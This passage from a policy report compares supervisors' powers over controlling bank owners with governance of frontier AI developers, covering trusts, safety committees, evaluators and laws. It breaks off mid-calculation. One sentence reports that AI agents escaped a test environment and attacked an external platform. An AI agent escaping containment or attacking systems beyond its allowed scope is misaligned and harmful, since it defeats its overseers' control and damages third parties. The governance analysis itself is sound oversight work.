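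Self-interest probably restrains Singapore's government. The country depends partly on international finance, and a scandal at its largest bank would hurt the government far more than a political loan could help it. Its ministers have also been in power for decades and expect to deal with the consequences of today's lending, unlike the governor in the earlier example, who only needs to survive the next election. A government without these incentives could copy Temasek's structure and still use its banks for political ends.

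It is impossible to tell from DBS alone which of these conditions matters. OCBC and UOB have also done well, so DBS's results may owe more to Singapore's economy and supervision than to the state's ownership structure. Norway's government owns 34 percent of DNB, the country's largest bank, which is also listed and profitable. This is only a partial check, because Norway is also a rich country with little corruption. A better test would be a bank with a minority state stake and a holding company like Temasek in a country where politicians regularly ask banks for favours. If such a bank refused those favours for a decade, through at least one change of government, there would be more reason to credit the structure.

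## When the supervisor acts on the owner

A ring-fencing order or a committee on related-party deals constrains the owner only through the bank's directors, whose seats depend on the owner. Supervisors can also bypass the board. They can test whether an owner is suitable, limit the owner's shareholding or years in office, and suspend the owner's voting rights. If that fails, they can order the owner to sell, remove a founder from management or take over the bank. The table gives a typical version of each power, starting with the mildest.

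| Power | Legal trigger | Who decides | Speed | How the owner can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a large stake, euro area | The stake will reach 10 percent, or later 20, 30 or 50 percent | European Central Bank (ECB) | 60 working days from a complete application, plus pauses | ECB review board, then EU courts |
| Fit-and-proper test of an existing owner, Germany | Facts that cast doubt on the owner's reputation | BaFin | No fixed deadline | Administrative courts |
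| Cap on a founder's stake or tenure, India | The bank's age, or the founder's years as chief executive | Reserve Bank of India (RBI) | Years | High Court |
| Suspension of votes, EU | Influence likely to harm the bank, or a purchase without approval | The supervisor, under national law | Can be immediate | Courts, while the suspension continues |
| Forced sale, Italy | The owner no longer passes the reputation test | Bank of Italy | 30 months in the best-known case | Administrative courts |
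| Removal of a founder as chief executive, India | Each new term needs approval | RBI | About four months at Yes Bank | Request to the RBI, then High Court |
| Takeover of the bank, India | Serious financial deterioration | RBI and the government | The same day | Courts, after the event |

### Who may buy a European bank

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), the Capital Requirements Directive, requires anyone planning to buy a "qualifying holding" in a bank to notify the supervisor first. A qualifying holding is a direct or indirect stake of at least 10 percent of the capital or votes, or a smaller stake that gives significant influence over management. A seat on the board or a veto over its decisions can give such influence, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *What is a qualifying holding?* People who act together count as one buyer, so three relatives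 acting together cannot avoid the test by taking 9 percent each.

The supervisor examines the buyer's reputation and finances, and the managers the buyer would appoint. It also considers whether the bank could still comply with banking rules as part of the buyer's group, and whether there are signs of money laundering. It may refuse only on these grounds or because the application is incomplete. If it does not object in writing before the deadline, the purchase is approved automatically.

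None of these criteria measures appetite for risk, so the test is better at keeping out dishonest or poor owners than reckless ones. A wealthy buyer with a clean record and qualified managers will normally pass, even one who intends to gamble with insured deposits. The directive also sets no limit on excess control rights, although a complicated pyramid can count against a buyer if it makes the bank hard to supervise.

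A 2024 amendment strengthened the checks on money laundering but left the power to suspend an owner's votes unchanged. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, bank supervisors must consult the authorities responsible for preventing money laundering, and a negative opinion from those authorities can justify a refusal. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the amendment into national law, and most missed the deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *CRD VI consequences for M&A transactions*.

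The 60-day limit is less strict than it looks. The General Court's *YH v European Central Bank* (2025), a judgment of the EU's lower court, describes a dispute over the German bank M.M. Warburg. One of its two main owners wanted to pass his stake to his children. He had transferred most of it, but kept a golden share, meaning a share with special voting power. It carried 51 percent of the votes in a family company that held about 40 percent of the bank's parent. His wife was to receive this share, which represented 0.01 percent of the family company's capital. Her cash-flow rights in the bank would have been

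0.0001 × 0.4024 = 0.00004,

or 0.004 percent. If the bank's shareholders lost 100 million euros, her part would be about 4,000 euros. The ECB nevertheless attributed all of the bank's votes to her, because it concluded that the parent's shareholders acted together. They had approved complicated resolutions unanimously and within very short periods.

The husband had been a managing director when the bank took part in "cum-ex" trades, a type of share deal that investors used to claim refunds of dividend tax nobody had paid. He was still under criminal investigation, and no court had convicted him. The ECB had serious doubts about his reputation and thought he would influence his wife. It also thought she lacked the necessary experience and money. BaFin had proposed allowing the transfer, but the ECB refused it on 5 May 2023, the last day of the assessment period.

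The wife had applied in November 2021, almost 18 months earlier. The assessment period did not start until February 2023, because BaFin considered her application incomplete until then. The General Court dismissed her challenge in November 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2025) lists the judgment as clarifying how far a relative's reputation can count against a buyer. The General Court also held that a supervisor may doubt an owner's reputation without a criminal conviction.

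According to the judgment, BaFin prepared in 2019 to remove the two main owners from the supervisory board and suspend their voting rights. Both resigned and appointed proxies to vote for them, so BaFin dropped the plan. But its review for 2021 found that the owners still influenced the bank. The ECB doubted that one of the proxies was independent, and the wife wrote that she was in regular contact with them.

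### India's limits on founders

The RBI has relied more on fixed ownership limits, which it can apply without judging anyone's character. According to The Asian Age's *Kotak Bank and RBI smoke peace pipe*, the founder's group could hold at most 40 percent of a new private bank in its first three years. The group's stake then had to fall to 20 percent within ten years and 15 percent within 15 years. The limits were meant to make a founder's bank widely held over time. They also reduce the founder's share of any losses, which weakens one reason for the founder to be cautious.

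According to Fortune India, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and Kotak Mahindra Bank began disagreeing over the founder's stake in 2008. Firstpost's *Kotak Mahindra Bank gets Reserve Bank's final approval for trimming promoters' stake* (2020) reports that the RBI eventually told the bank to cut the stake to 20 percent of its paid-up capital by the end of 2018 and 15 percent by March 2020. Uday Kotak, the founder and chief executive, still held 29.96 percent at the end of 2019.

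In August 2018 the bank tried to meet the first deadline by issuing preference shares, which pay a dividend but normally carry no vote. Suppose that a bank has ordinary shares with a face value of 100 and the founder owns 30 of them. If it issues preference shares with a face value of 52 to other investors, the founder's part of the total capital falls to

30 / 152 = 19.7 percent.

The founder still has 30 percent of the votes. This was the figure Kotak Mahindra Bank reported, and the RBI refused to accept it.

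The RBI sent the bank a formal notice in October, according to Outlook Business' *Explained*, and in December the bank asked the Bombay High Court to overturn the limit. The bank argued that the RBI could not change the terms of a licence it had already granted. No private bank had taken the regulator to court before, Fortune India reports. The bank and the RBI settled in January 2020. The founder's group had to reduce its holding to 26 percent and limit its votes to 20 percent immediately and 15 percent from April, according to Outlook Business and BloombergQuint's *Kotak Mahindra Bank Gets RBI Approval To Cut Promoter Shareholding* (2020).

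The Wire called the settlement a "one-man exception" that the RBI never explained and that damaged the regulator's credibility. In November 2021 the RBI raised the long-term limit for all founders to 26 percent, so Kotak's stake was no longer an exception. The terms also had some merit. Kotak had 26 percent of the shares but only 15 percent of the votes, the opposite of excess control rights, which gave him less power to take money out of the bank and more to lose if it failed. The vote limit did not, however, stop him from running the bank as chief executive.

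In April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India limited founders and large shareholders to 12 years as a bank's chief executive, or 15 with its special permission. A hired chief executive may serve 15. The limit applied to Uday Kotak, the founder of Kotak Mahindra Bank, who stepped down in September 2023 after 20 years as chief executive. An outsider, Ashok Vaswani, later took over.

Fixed shareholding limits are hard to dispute, but they target risk poorly. Kotak Mahindra Bank was sound throughout the dispute. At Yes Bank, which failed, founder Rana Kapoor and his companies held only about 11 percent in 2018, below the strictest of the limits. Kapoor's power came from having run the bank since it opened, which a limit on shares does not restrict.

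### Suspending votes and forcing a sale

Under Article 26 of the Capital Requirements Directive, if an existing owner's influence is likely to harm the bank's sound management, the supervisor must take measures to end that situation. It may give orders, penalise managers or suspend the owner's votes. Suspension leaves the owner with the shares and dividends, so it can be temporary and is easier to justify than a forced sale.

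It does not always leave a widely held bank behind. Suppose that an owner has 51 percent of the votes, another investor has 25 percent and small shareholders have the rest. If the owner's shares drop out of the count, the second investor has

25 / 49 = 51 percent

of the remaining votes and can choose the board. A supervisor that suspends one owner therefore has to examine the next one. This may be why proxies appealed to BaFin.

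Silvio Berlusconi, a former Italian prime minister, controlled Fininvest, a large shareholder in the parent of Banca Mediolanum. In 2014, after he had received a final conviction for tax fraud, the Bank of Italy immediately suspended the votes attached to Fininvest's shares above 9.99 percent and ordered the sale of those shares within 30 months. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the order in March 2016, before the sale had taken place, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024).

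The parent had meanwhile merged into the bank, and the ECB treated Fininvest's stake in the merged bank as a new purchase and refused to approve it. In September 2024 the Court of Justice annulled that decision too. It held that Berlusconi had bought nothing in 2016 and had only kept a stake he had acquired before the relevant rules applied in Italy. By then the litigation had lasted ten years, and Berlusconi had died in 2023.

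An approval rule applies only when someone makes a purchase, so it may never apply to a founder who has owned the bank since it opened. The supervisor checks the first shareholders when it grants the licence, before there is any record of how they run a bank. After that, it has to rely on Article 26 and show that the owner is likely to do harm. Speed also mattered, because the suspension took effect before any court could consider it, while the 30 months allowed for a fair sale gave Fininvest time to win in court.

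### Why removing Yes Bank's founder did not save it

A private bank in India needs the RBI's approval each time it appoints or reappoints its chief executive, so the RBI can remove a founder by refusing a new term. Yes Bank's shareholders approved three more years for Kapoor in June 2018. On 30 August, two days before the old term ended, the RBI let Kapoor stay "till further notice", according to Quartz's *India’s central bank has booted yet another top banker*. In a letter of 17 September, it set 31 January 2019 as Kapoor's last day. The RBI refused the bank's request for more time to find a successor, as Oman Observer's *India’s Yes Bank told to find new CEO by February 1, 2019* (2018) reports.

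The RBI gave no public reasons for trimming Rana Kapoor's term, and Finsec Law Advisors' *YES Bank* criticised it for this. According to unnamed sources cited in Zee Business' *This is why RBI trimmed Rana Kapoor term at Yes Bank*, the letter referred to "serious lapses" in governance and "highly irregular" credit management. FinTech Futures' *RBI says no to Yes Bank CEO staying on* notes that the RBI had already found the bank under-reported its bad loans by 104.7 billion rupees (about $1.4 billion) over two financial years. The board had nevertheless proposed a full new term for Kapoor.

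Ravneet Gill, previously the head of Deutsche Bank in India, took over in March 2019. Gill planned to give the board more power over risk, which The Quint's *Yes Bank’s Second Life After Rana Kapoor* called "something unheard of in Yes Bank’s history". The risk committee could now do its job, but the bank had already made the loans that the committee might have stopped.

In April Gill reported a quarterly loss of about 15 billion rupees and disclosed a watch list of doubtful loans totalling 100 billion rupees. The share price fell 30 percent in a day. The RBI had removed the founder without knowing how large the losses were. BloombergQuint's *A Year On, Ravneet Gill Struggles To Keep Yes Bank Afloat* points out that the RBI's own review of the bank's assets had apparently missed the problem.

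Deccan Herald's *Where was RBI when Yes Bank was tanking* estimates that just before the collapse the bank had 314 billion rupees of stressed loans waiting for write-off, mostly from Kapoor's time, and another 90 billion of bad loans. Its net worth was 270 billion. Writing off everything would have left

270 − 314 − 90 = −134 billion rupees.

That assumes borrowers would repay nothing. On the same figures, a 67 percent loss on these loans would have wiped out the bank's net worth, and a much smaller loss would have put it in breach of its capital requirements.

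Yes Bank therefore needed new equity more than a new chief executive, and Kapoor's removal made the equity harder to raise. The shares fell about 30 percent when the RBI refused him a new term, so the bank would have had to issue far more of them to raise the same amount. Investors also had good reason to wonder what the RBI knew. Leaving Kapoor in place would probably have been worse, because the bank would have kept lending and hiding its losses. The RBI's mistake was to let so much time pass between removing the founder and replacing the capital.

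The Reserve Bank of India's *Yes Bank Ltd. placed under Moratorium* (2020) says the RBI delayed because it preferred a rescue by private investors and gave the bank's managers time to find some. Several investors held talks with RBI officials, but none put in money, and the bank steadily lost deposits. On 5 March 2020, almost 18 months after the letter about Kapoor, the government imposed a moratorium at the RBI's request. Business Standard reported that depositors could withdraw no more than 50,000 rupees without permission.

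The takeover was much faster than the removal. On the same day, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Supersession of the Board of Directors* (2020), the RBI replaced the board with an administrator, Prashant Kumar, a former finance chief of the State Bank of India. The RBI published a draft rescue plan a day later. The State Bank of India and several private banks then bought new shares, and the moratorium ended on 18 March. According to ThePrint, Kumar stayed on as chief executive until April 2026, by which time the bank had recovered. The RBI could have arranged such a rescue earlier, but before the bank was visibly failing it would have had trouble justifying it to the shareholders and the banks that paid.

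### Taking over the bank

When a supervisor takes over a bank, administrators replace the directors, which removes the owner's power in one step. The owner can challenge the takeover in court, but the administrators may have finished by the time the court decides. In December 2018, for example, the Malacalza family, the largest shareholder in Genoa's Banca Carige, blocked a capital increase that the bank needed. Most of the directors resigned, and in January 2019 the ECB appointed temporary administrators. New investors recapitalised the bank later that year, which reduced the family's stake from over a quarter to about 2 percent.

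A small shareholder sued, and in October 2022 the General Court annulled the ECB's decision to take control of Carige. By then another bank had bought Carige. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice refers a case concerning ECB’s takeover* reports that the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in July 2025 and sent the case back. Courts stopped the Bank of Italy from forcing Fininvest to sell, but no ruling on the ECB's takeover could still restore the Malacalza family's old position at Carige.

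Baoshang Bank in Inner Mongolia needed a different kind of takeover because its owner, the Tomorrow group, had already emptied it. The group was a network of companies under the financier Xiao Jianhua. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover team, described its findings in a 2020 article in the magazine *China Finance*. Chinese law already required approval for a stake of 5 percent, so the group held its 89 percent through 35 companies, the same method the owner of Saigon Commercial Bank used. Between 2005 and 2019 the group took 347 loans from the bank through 209 shell companies. It still owed 156 billion yuan (more than $20 billion), all of it bad debt.

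Zhou wrote that the bank had a complete set of governance bodies and rules on paper, but that they had no real effect. The local supervisors did not make up for this. Chinese investigators later brought corruption cases against several officials of the banking regulator's Inner Mongolia office, including its former head. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 on Xiao's business dealings with relatives of Chinese leaders, and these connections may also have discouraged officials from looking closely.

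As at Yes Bank, the authorities dealt with the man in charge well before they dealt with the bank. Xiao disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in January 2017 and was later held in custody on the mainland. According to Zhou, investigators found that year that the group owed the bank about 150 billion yuan and could not repay it. Baoshang stopped publishing annual reports, but it stayed open and kept borrowing from other banks. The central bank and the banking regulator took it over on 24 May 2019. In 2022 a Shanghai court sentenced Xiao to 13 years in prison.

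The takeover showed why supervisors hesitate to act against an owner, because doing so can affect depositors and lenders at banks that have done nothing wrong. The authorities guaranteed all personal deposits and other claims up to 50 million yuan, but larger creditors, including other banks, had to accept a loss on part of their money. Chinese banks had assumed that the state would always protect them from such losses, so they became reluctant to lend to any small bank. The central bank had to supply extra cash to the market, and within weeks it was backing the debt of another troubled lender, Bank of Jinzhou.

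China's banking regulator issued rules on the conduct of major shareholders in 2021. They cover anyone with at least 15 percent of a large national bank or 10 percent of a city or rural commercial bank, as well as some smaller holders, such as those that nominate two or more directors. These shareholders may not tell a bank to make a loan, set its business plan, interfere in appointments outside the proper procedures, or require the board to get their consent before making a decision.

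Under one of the rules, a major shareholder who has pledged more than half of their shares as security for borrowing automatically loses the right to vote them, and the directors that shareholder nominated lose their votes on the board. A shareholder who has borrowed against the stake has less of their own money at risk and may badly need cash from the bank. The regulator only has to count pledged shares, whereas a European supervisor has to show that an owner's influence is likely to do harm. The rules also call for each bank's board to assess its major shareholders every year and report to the regulator, but at a bank like Baoshang the owner would have chosen the people writing the assessment.

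### Does the threat help the risk committee?

These cases suggest that supervisors act late against owners. Owners and bribed inspectors hide information, as at Baoshang. Court cases can take ten years. Removing an owner can frighten investors, and taking over a bank can frighten depositors at other banks. If owners expect these obstacles, they have little reason to fear the supervisor, and a risk committee's threat to involve the supervisor will sound weak.

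The opposing view is that failed banks are the wrong cases to study. At a well-run bank, an owner may give way when the CRO objects, knowing that the supervisor reads the minutes and could suspend the owner's voting rights, and nobody outside the bank would hear about it. On this view, the CRO and the committee get their influence from the supervisor's power to remove an owner, which the supervisor rarely has to use.

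The earlier example of the gamble shows when that could work. The owner compares 7 + F from the safe asset with 15 + F/2 from the gamble, where F is the value of staying in business. Now suppose that a supervisor who sees the gamble removes the owner with probability p, even if the gamble succeeds. The owner keeps this year's money but loses F. The safe asset is better if

7 + F > 15 + (1 − p) × F / 2,

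which simplifies to

F > 16 / (1 + p).

If the probability of removal is one quarter, the threshold for F, the value of the bank's future to its owner, falls from 16 to 12.8, and if removal is certain it falls to 8. The threat of certain removal therefore changes the behaviour of owners with F between 8 and 16. An owner whose bank has poor prospects, with F below 8, gambles anyway. A forced sale at a fair price is a weaker threat than in the formula, because the buyer pays the owner for part of F.

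This fits the cases fairly well. Owners gave way to pressure when their banks were valuable and had good prospects. Bandhan Bank in India, whose parent company held over 80 percent of it, missed the RBI's deadline to cut that stake to 40 percent. In September 2018 the RBI barred the bank from opening branches without permission and froze the chief executive's pay. The parent cut its stake to 40 percent within two years through a merger and a share sale. The investors in N26 also had growth to protect when BaFin threatened the bank's managers. By contrast, Baoshang's owner, Tomorrow, had already taken more from the bank than it was worth, so losing it was little punishment.

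Bandhan's parent gave up shares and N26's founders gave up their posts, but neither case shows that an owner's fear of the supervisor helped a CRO win an argument about a loan. Yes Bank offers more direct evidence against such an effect. Throughout Kapoor's time running the bank, the RBI could have refused Kapoor a new term, and it had publicly criticised the bank's reporting of bad loans. The directors still backed Kapoor, and the board gained power over risk only after Kapoor left. The threat may not have been credible until 2018, because the RBI had seldom removed the head of a large private bank. If so, a power that a supervisor never uses may do little to help the risk committee.

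Studies across many banks have not settled the question. Caprio and colleagues' null result for powerful supervisors is little help, because a supervisor may have legal powers that nobody expects it to use.

Europe may offer a better test. The ECB has decided who may hold large stakes in all euro-area banks since 4 November 2014, according to the guide circulated by the National Bank of Belgium (2024). National supervisors kept daily supervision of smaller banks, so the main change for those banks was who judged a new owner or an heir. In the Warburg case, the ECB was stricter than BaFin. Researchers could compare risk before and after that date at smaller banks with a controlling owner and at smaller, widely held banks in the same country. If the threat matters, risk should have fallen more at the controlled banks, especially where the owner was old enough to be planning a transfer to the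 next generation. If risk fell only at banks with a strong CRO, that would be the best evidence that the threat works through internal risk governance.

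## What the banking record implies for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, most of the leading American developers trade on a stock exchange, though they used to look like large founder-owned startups. Public investors have still gained very little say in any of these companies. Two of the best known, Anthropic and OpenAI, answer to bodies unlike any of the owners in the bank studies.

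### Who controls the leading developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The day before, it announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, according to the company's filing, quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

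Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds a share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by seven of the founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that in practice the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders can choose the other three. Neither share entitles its holder to any profits.

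Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast their joint vote. Without a majority, the votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Employees have a separate class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

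The founders' own money at stake is much smaller than their vote. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares makes up about 5 percent of the company, which implies some 17 billion shares in all. The seven therefore hold

7 × 240 million / 17 billion = 0.10,

or about 10 percent. Their excess control rights in a general vote are about 40 percentage points. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would cut the total to 2 percent and widen the gap to 48 points without costing them the vote. Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but these shares have no general vote.

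OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the first step towards a listing in June, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) gives 2027 as a possible date. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a critical article written with Orson Aguilar, points out that this power comes from a special share. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still control the board.

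Control is more conventional at the other American developers. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of the votes at Meta while owning roughly 14 percent of the shares, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. At Alphabet, Google's parent, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes, though neither runs the company. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is now part of the rocket maker SpaceX. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put Musk's voting power at more than 82 percent when SpaceX was about to list in June. Musk is also SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman.

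China's Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, gives a partnership of its senior managers the right to nominate a majority of the board. Under the company's articles, shareholders need 95 percent of the votes at a meeting to remove that right.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Stock market status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and seven founders can choose three | Listed since November 2026 |
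| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation chooses all | Private, preparing to list |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Listed |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Listed |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Listed since June 2026 |
| Alibaba | A partnership of managers nominates a majority | Listed |

Zuckerberg and Musk are in much the same position as a bank founder with a majority of the votes, so the lessons about committees and risk officers apply most directly to them. The trust and the foundation are most like Spain's savings banks, where the people in control had no stake of their own.

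### Controllers with nothing to gain

Trustees without shares have no financial reason to take risks or to avoid them. At the Spanish savings banks, the important factor seemed to be whether the people in charge understood banking. Anthropic's trustees include Ben Bernanke, who supervised the largest American banks as chair of the Federal Reserve, along with a physicist, a national security specialist and the head of a global health organisation. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that is right, the trustees will probably find it easier to recognise a badly run board than a dangerous model.

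Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a 2023 design under which the trustees were to receive advance notice of certain important board actions. That would give them time to object, but their main sanction is to replace directors.

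The founders helped select the first trustees, Stokel-Walker writes. Trustees now choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, according to Zinner. Unlike an independent director at a controlled bank, a trustee who angers the founders needs only the other trustees' support to stay in office.

OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal control of a company may not be enough to make a chief executive's dismissal last. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board, which controlled the business, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and investors also objected. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. According to Fortune, the board acted partly because of safety concerns, but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown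 in trust instead.

No shareholder outvoted the board. A bank keeps its loans and branches when its founder leaves, but much of an AI developer's value lies in a few hundred researchers who can find new jobs in a week. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to side with a founder who is making the company more valuable. Anthropic's trust faces the same combination of founders and employees, and both groups have formal votes there.

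### Safety committees and risk officers

OpenAI has the clearest equivalent of a board risk committee. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes the committee to stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. A bank's risk committee can usually only make recommendations, so OpenAI's committee has more formal power.

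The committee acts late, however. A staff group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To intervene, the committee has to reverse a decision that the chief executive has already made, probably with a launch date approaching.

Its independence also depends on the Foundation's board. Nine of that board's 11 members are also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the first year under the agreement. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, one of the largest American banks, joined in July and sit on both boards. Both have experienced bank supervision as leaders of supervised banks. Ellen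 Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that directors of both bodies will be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

At Anthropic it is less clear who makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The Basel Committee wants a bank's chair to be a non-executive director, but Anthropic's chair is its president, Daniela Amodei. The company does have a responsible scaling officer, an executive responsible for its safety policy. In October 2024 it gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a founder who was also its chief science officer, replacing another founder. A bank could not combine the posts of CRO and head of lending in this way. But a founder is hard to dismiss, so Kaplan had more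 protection than most CROs.

Stock exchange rules add little. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that the company intended to use the exemptions for controlled companies. These exemptions do not cover the audit committee, which must still consist of independent directors. But audit committees mainly examine accounts, and a dangerous model may not affect the accounts until it has done serious damage.

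The European Union asks for more. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety assigns responsibility for the gravest risks in a way that closely follows the three lines of defence. A developer can meet this part of the Code by doing four things:

| Task | Who should have it | Closest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
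| Owning the risk | Executives who run research or products | Head of lending |
| Supporting and monitoring them | An executive who does not run research or products | Chief risk officer |
| Overseeing the process | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Board risk committee |
| Checking that it works | An internal auditor or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |

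Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies' models with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. The Code does not address who elects the members of the oversight committee, and at SpaceX Musk elects them.

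American rules on internal controls are newer and mostly voluntary. Six companies, including the five American developers in the table above, signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Its latest timetable requires them to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, who will start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

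California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects staff rather than requiring committees. If employees who assess or manage the gravest risks report a serious danger to the authorities, developers may not retaliate against them. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, and must share those reports with the directors at least once a quarter. This protection is narrower than what the EU gives a bank's head of risk, but it may be more useful under a controlling founder, because a court can order a remedy without the founder's consent.

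### Resident examiners by invitation

Large banks have long had government examiners working in their offices. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced an arrangement that it compared to this practice. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

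OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter, because a report that appears six weeks after a model's release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to release it.

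METR's role at Anthropic only partly resembles that of a bank examiner. METR works there under an agreement with the company, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. If examiners find something wrong, their agency can order changes or limit the bank's business. METR's main sanction is publicity, which bank examiners do not need to get results, so they publish almost nothing about individual banks.

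The effect of outside review depends on whether the people who read the reports have the power to act. Ordinary Anthropic shareholders can sell their shares but cannot change the board. Because the trustees can change it, METR's access and the trust's votes are more effective together than separately. No one reading an auditor's report on SpaceX would be in a position like the trustees', because Musk can replace any director who acts on it. The governments that regulate these companies will also read the reports, much as bank supervisors read the minutes of risk committees.

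### Which bank safeguards would bind, and against whom

In banking, internal controls worked best when the owner also wanted to stop the risk, and the same should hold for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents were closer to a trader who evades the bank's limits than to an owner who raises them. OpenAI had no reason to want this, and Altman would presumably have supported a risk officer who could have prevented it.

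Other risks come from decisions at the top, such as how fast to develop more capable models, how much to spend on safety, or whether to release a model that a rival is about to match. These decisions resemble the plan to double a bank's property lending. A safety executive can object, but the people who control the company decide. Anyone applying a bank safeguard to an AI developer should therefore ask whom it could restrain and who would enforce it.

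| Bank safeguard | Closest equivalent for AI | Whom it can restrain | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI's safety committee, and the committee in the EU Code | Staff and executives, and a founder who did not choose the members | California's attorney general for OpenAI, and the European Commission |
| Protected risk officer | Independent safety executive in the EU Code, and California's rules on retaliation | Heads of research and products | European Commission and California's courts |
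| Directors the owner did not choose | Anthropic's trust | Founders, unless employees join them against the trust | The trustees |
| Resident examiners | METR and other evaluators | Anyone who fears bad publicity | Nobody, beyond the agreement itself |
| Limits on related parties | Ordinary company and charity law | Executives with outside investments | Courts and attorneys general |
| Approval of owners | None in AI law | Nobody | Nobody |
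| Suspension of votes | None in AI law | Nobody | Nobody |
| Takeover of a failing company | None in AI law | Nobody | Nobody |

Related-party dealing is already an issue at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. One of them, the chip maker Cerebras, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. OpenAI's president and another director also own Cerebras shares. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this self-dealing, but personal stakes do not prove that the price was too high. At a bank, all three would have had to stay out of the decision. A similar rule at OpenAI would protect its investors and its charity. It would affect safety indirectly, by removing one personal reason to expand quickly.

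Suppliers create similar pressure at Anthropic. Google supplies it with computing power, owns part of it and competes with it. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Like a bank's debts, these payments do not shrink in a bad year, which gives the company a reason to release its next model on time. Still, the share sale raised about $117 billion after fees and expenses, enough to cover the payments due in those 12 months.

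A ring-fence is harder to imagine at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where the AI laboratory is one part of a larger business. A law could require such a laboratory to become a subsidiary whose own directors would control its models and safety budget. But Banco Espírito Santo had a separate board and a formal ring-fence, and the owner's group bypassed both. The models would also still run in the parent's data centres.

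### When the loss falls outside the company

The case for watching a bank's owner rests on losses that depositors and the public bear. With AI, much more of the loss could fall outside the company. Suppose that a developer is worth $1,000 billion and can add $100 billion to its value by releasing a model early. There is a 1 percent chance that the model causes a disaster costing $20,000 billion in total, including the shareholders' entire investment. On average, shareholders gain

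0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 billion dollars,

while the average result for everyone, shareholders included, is

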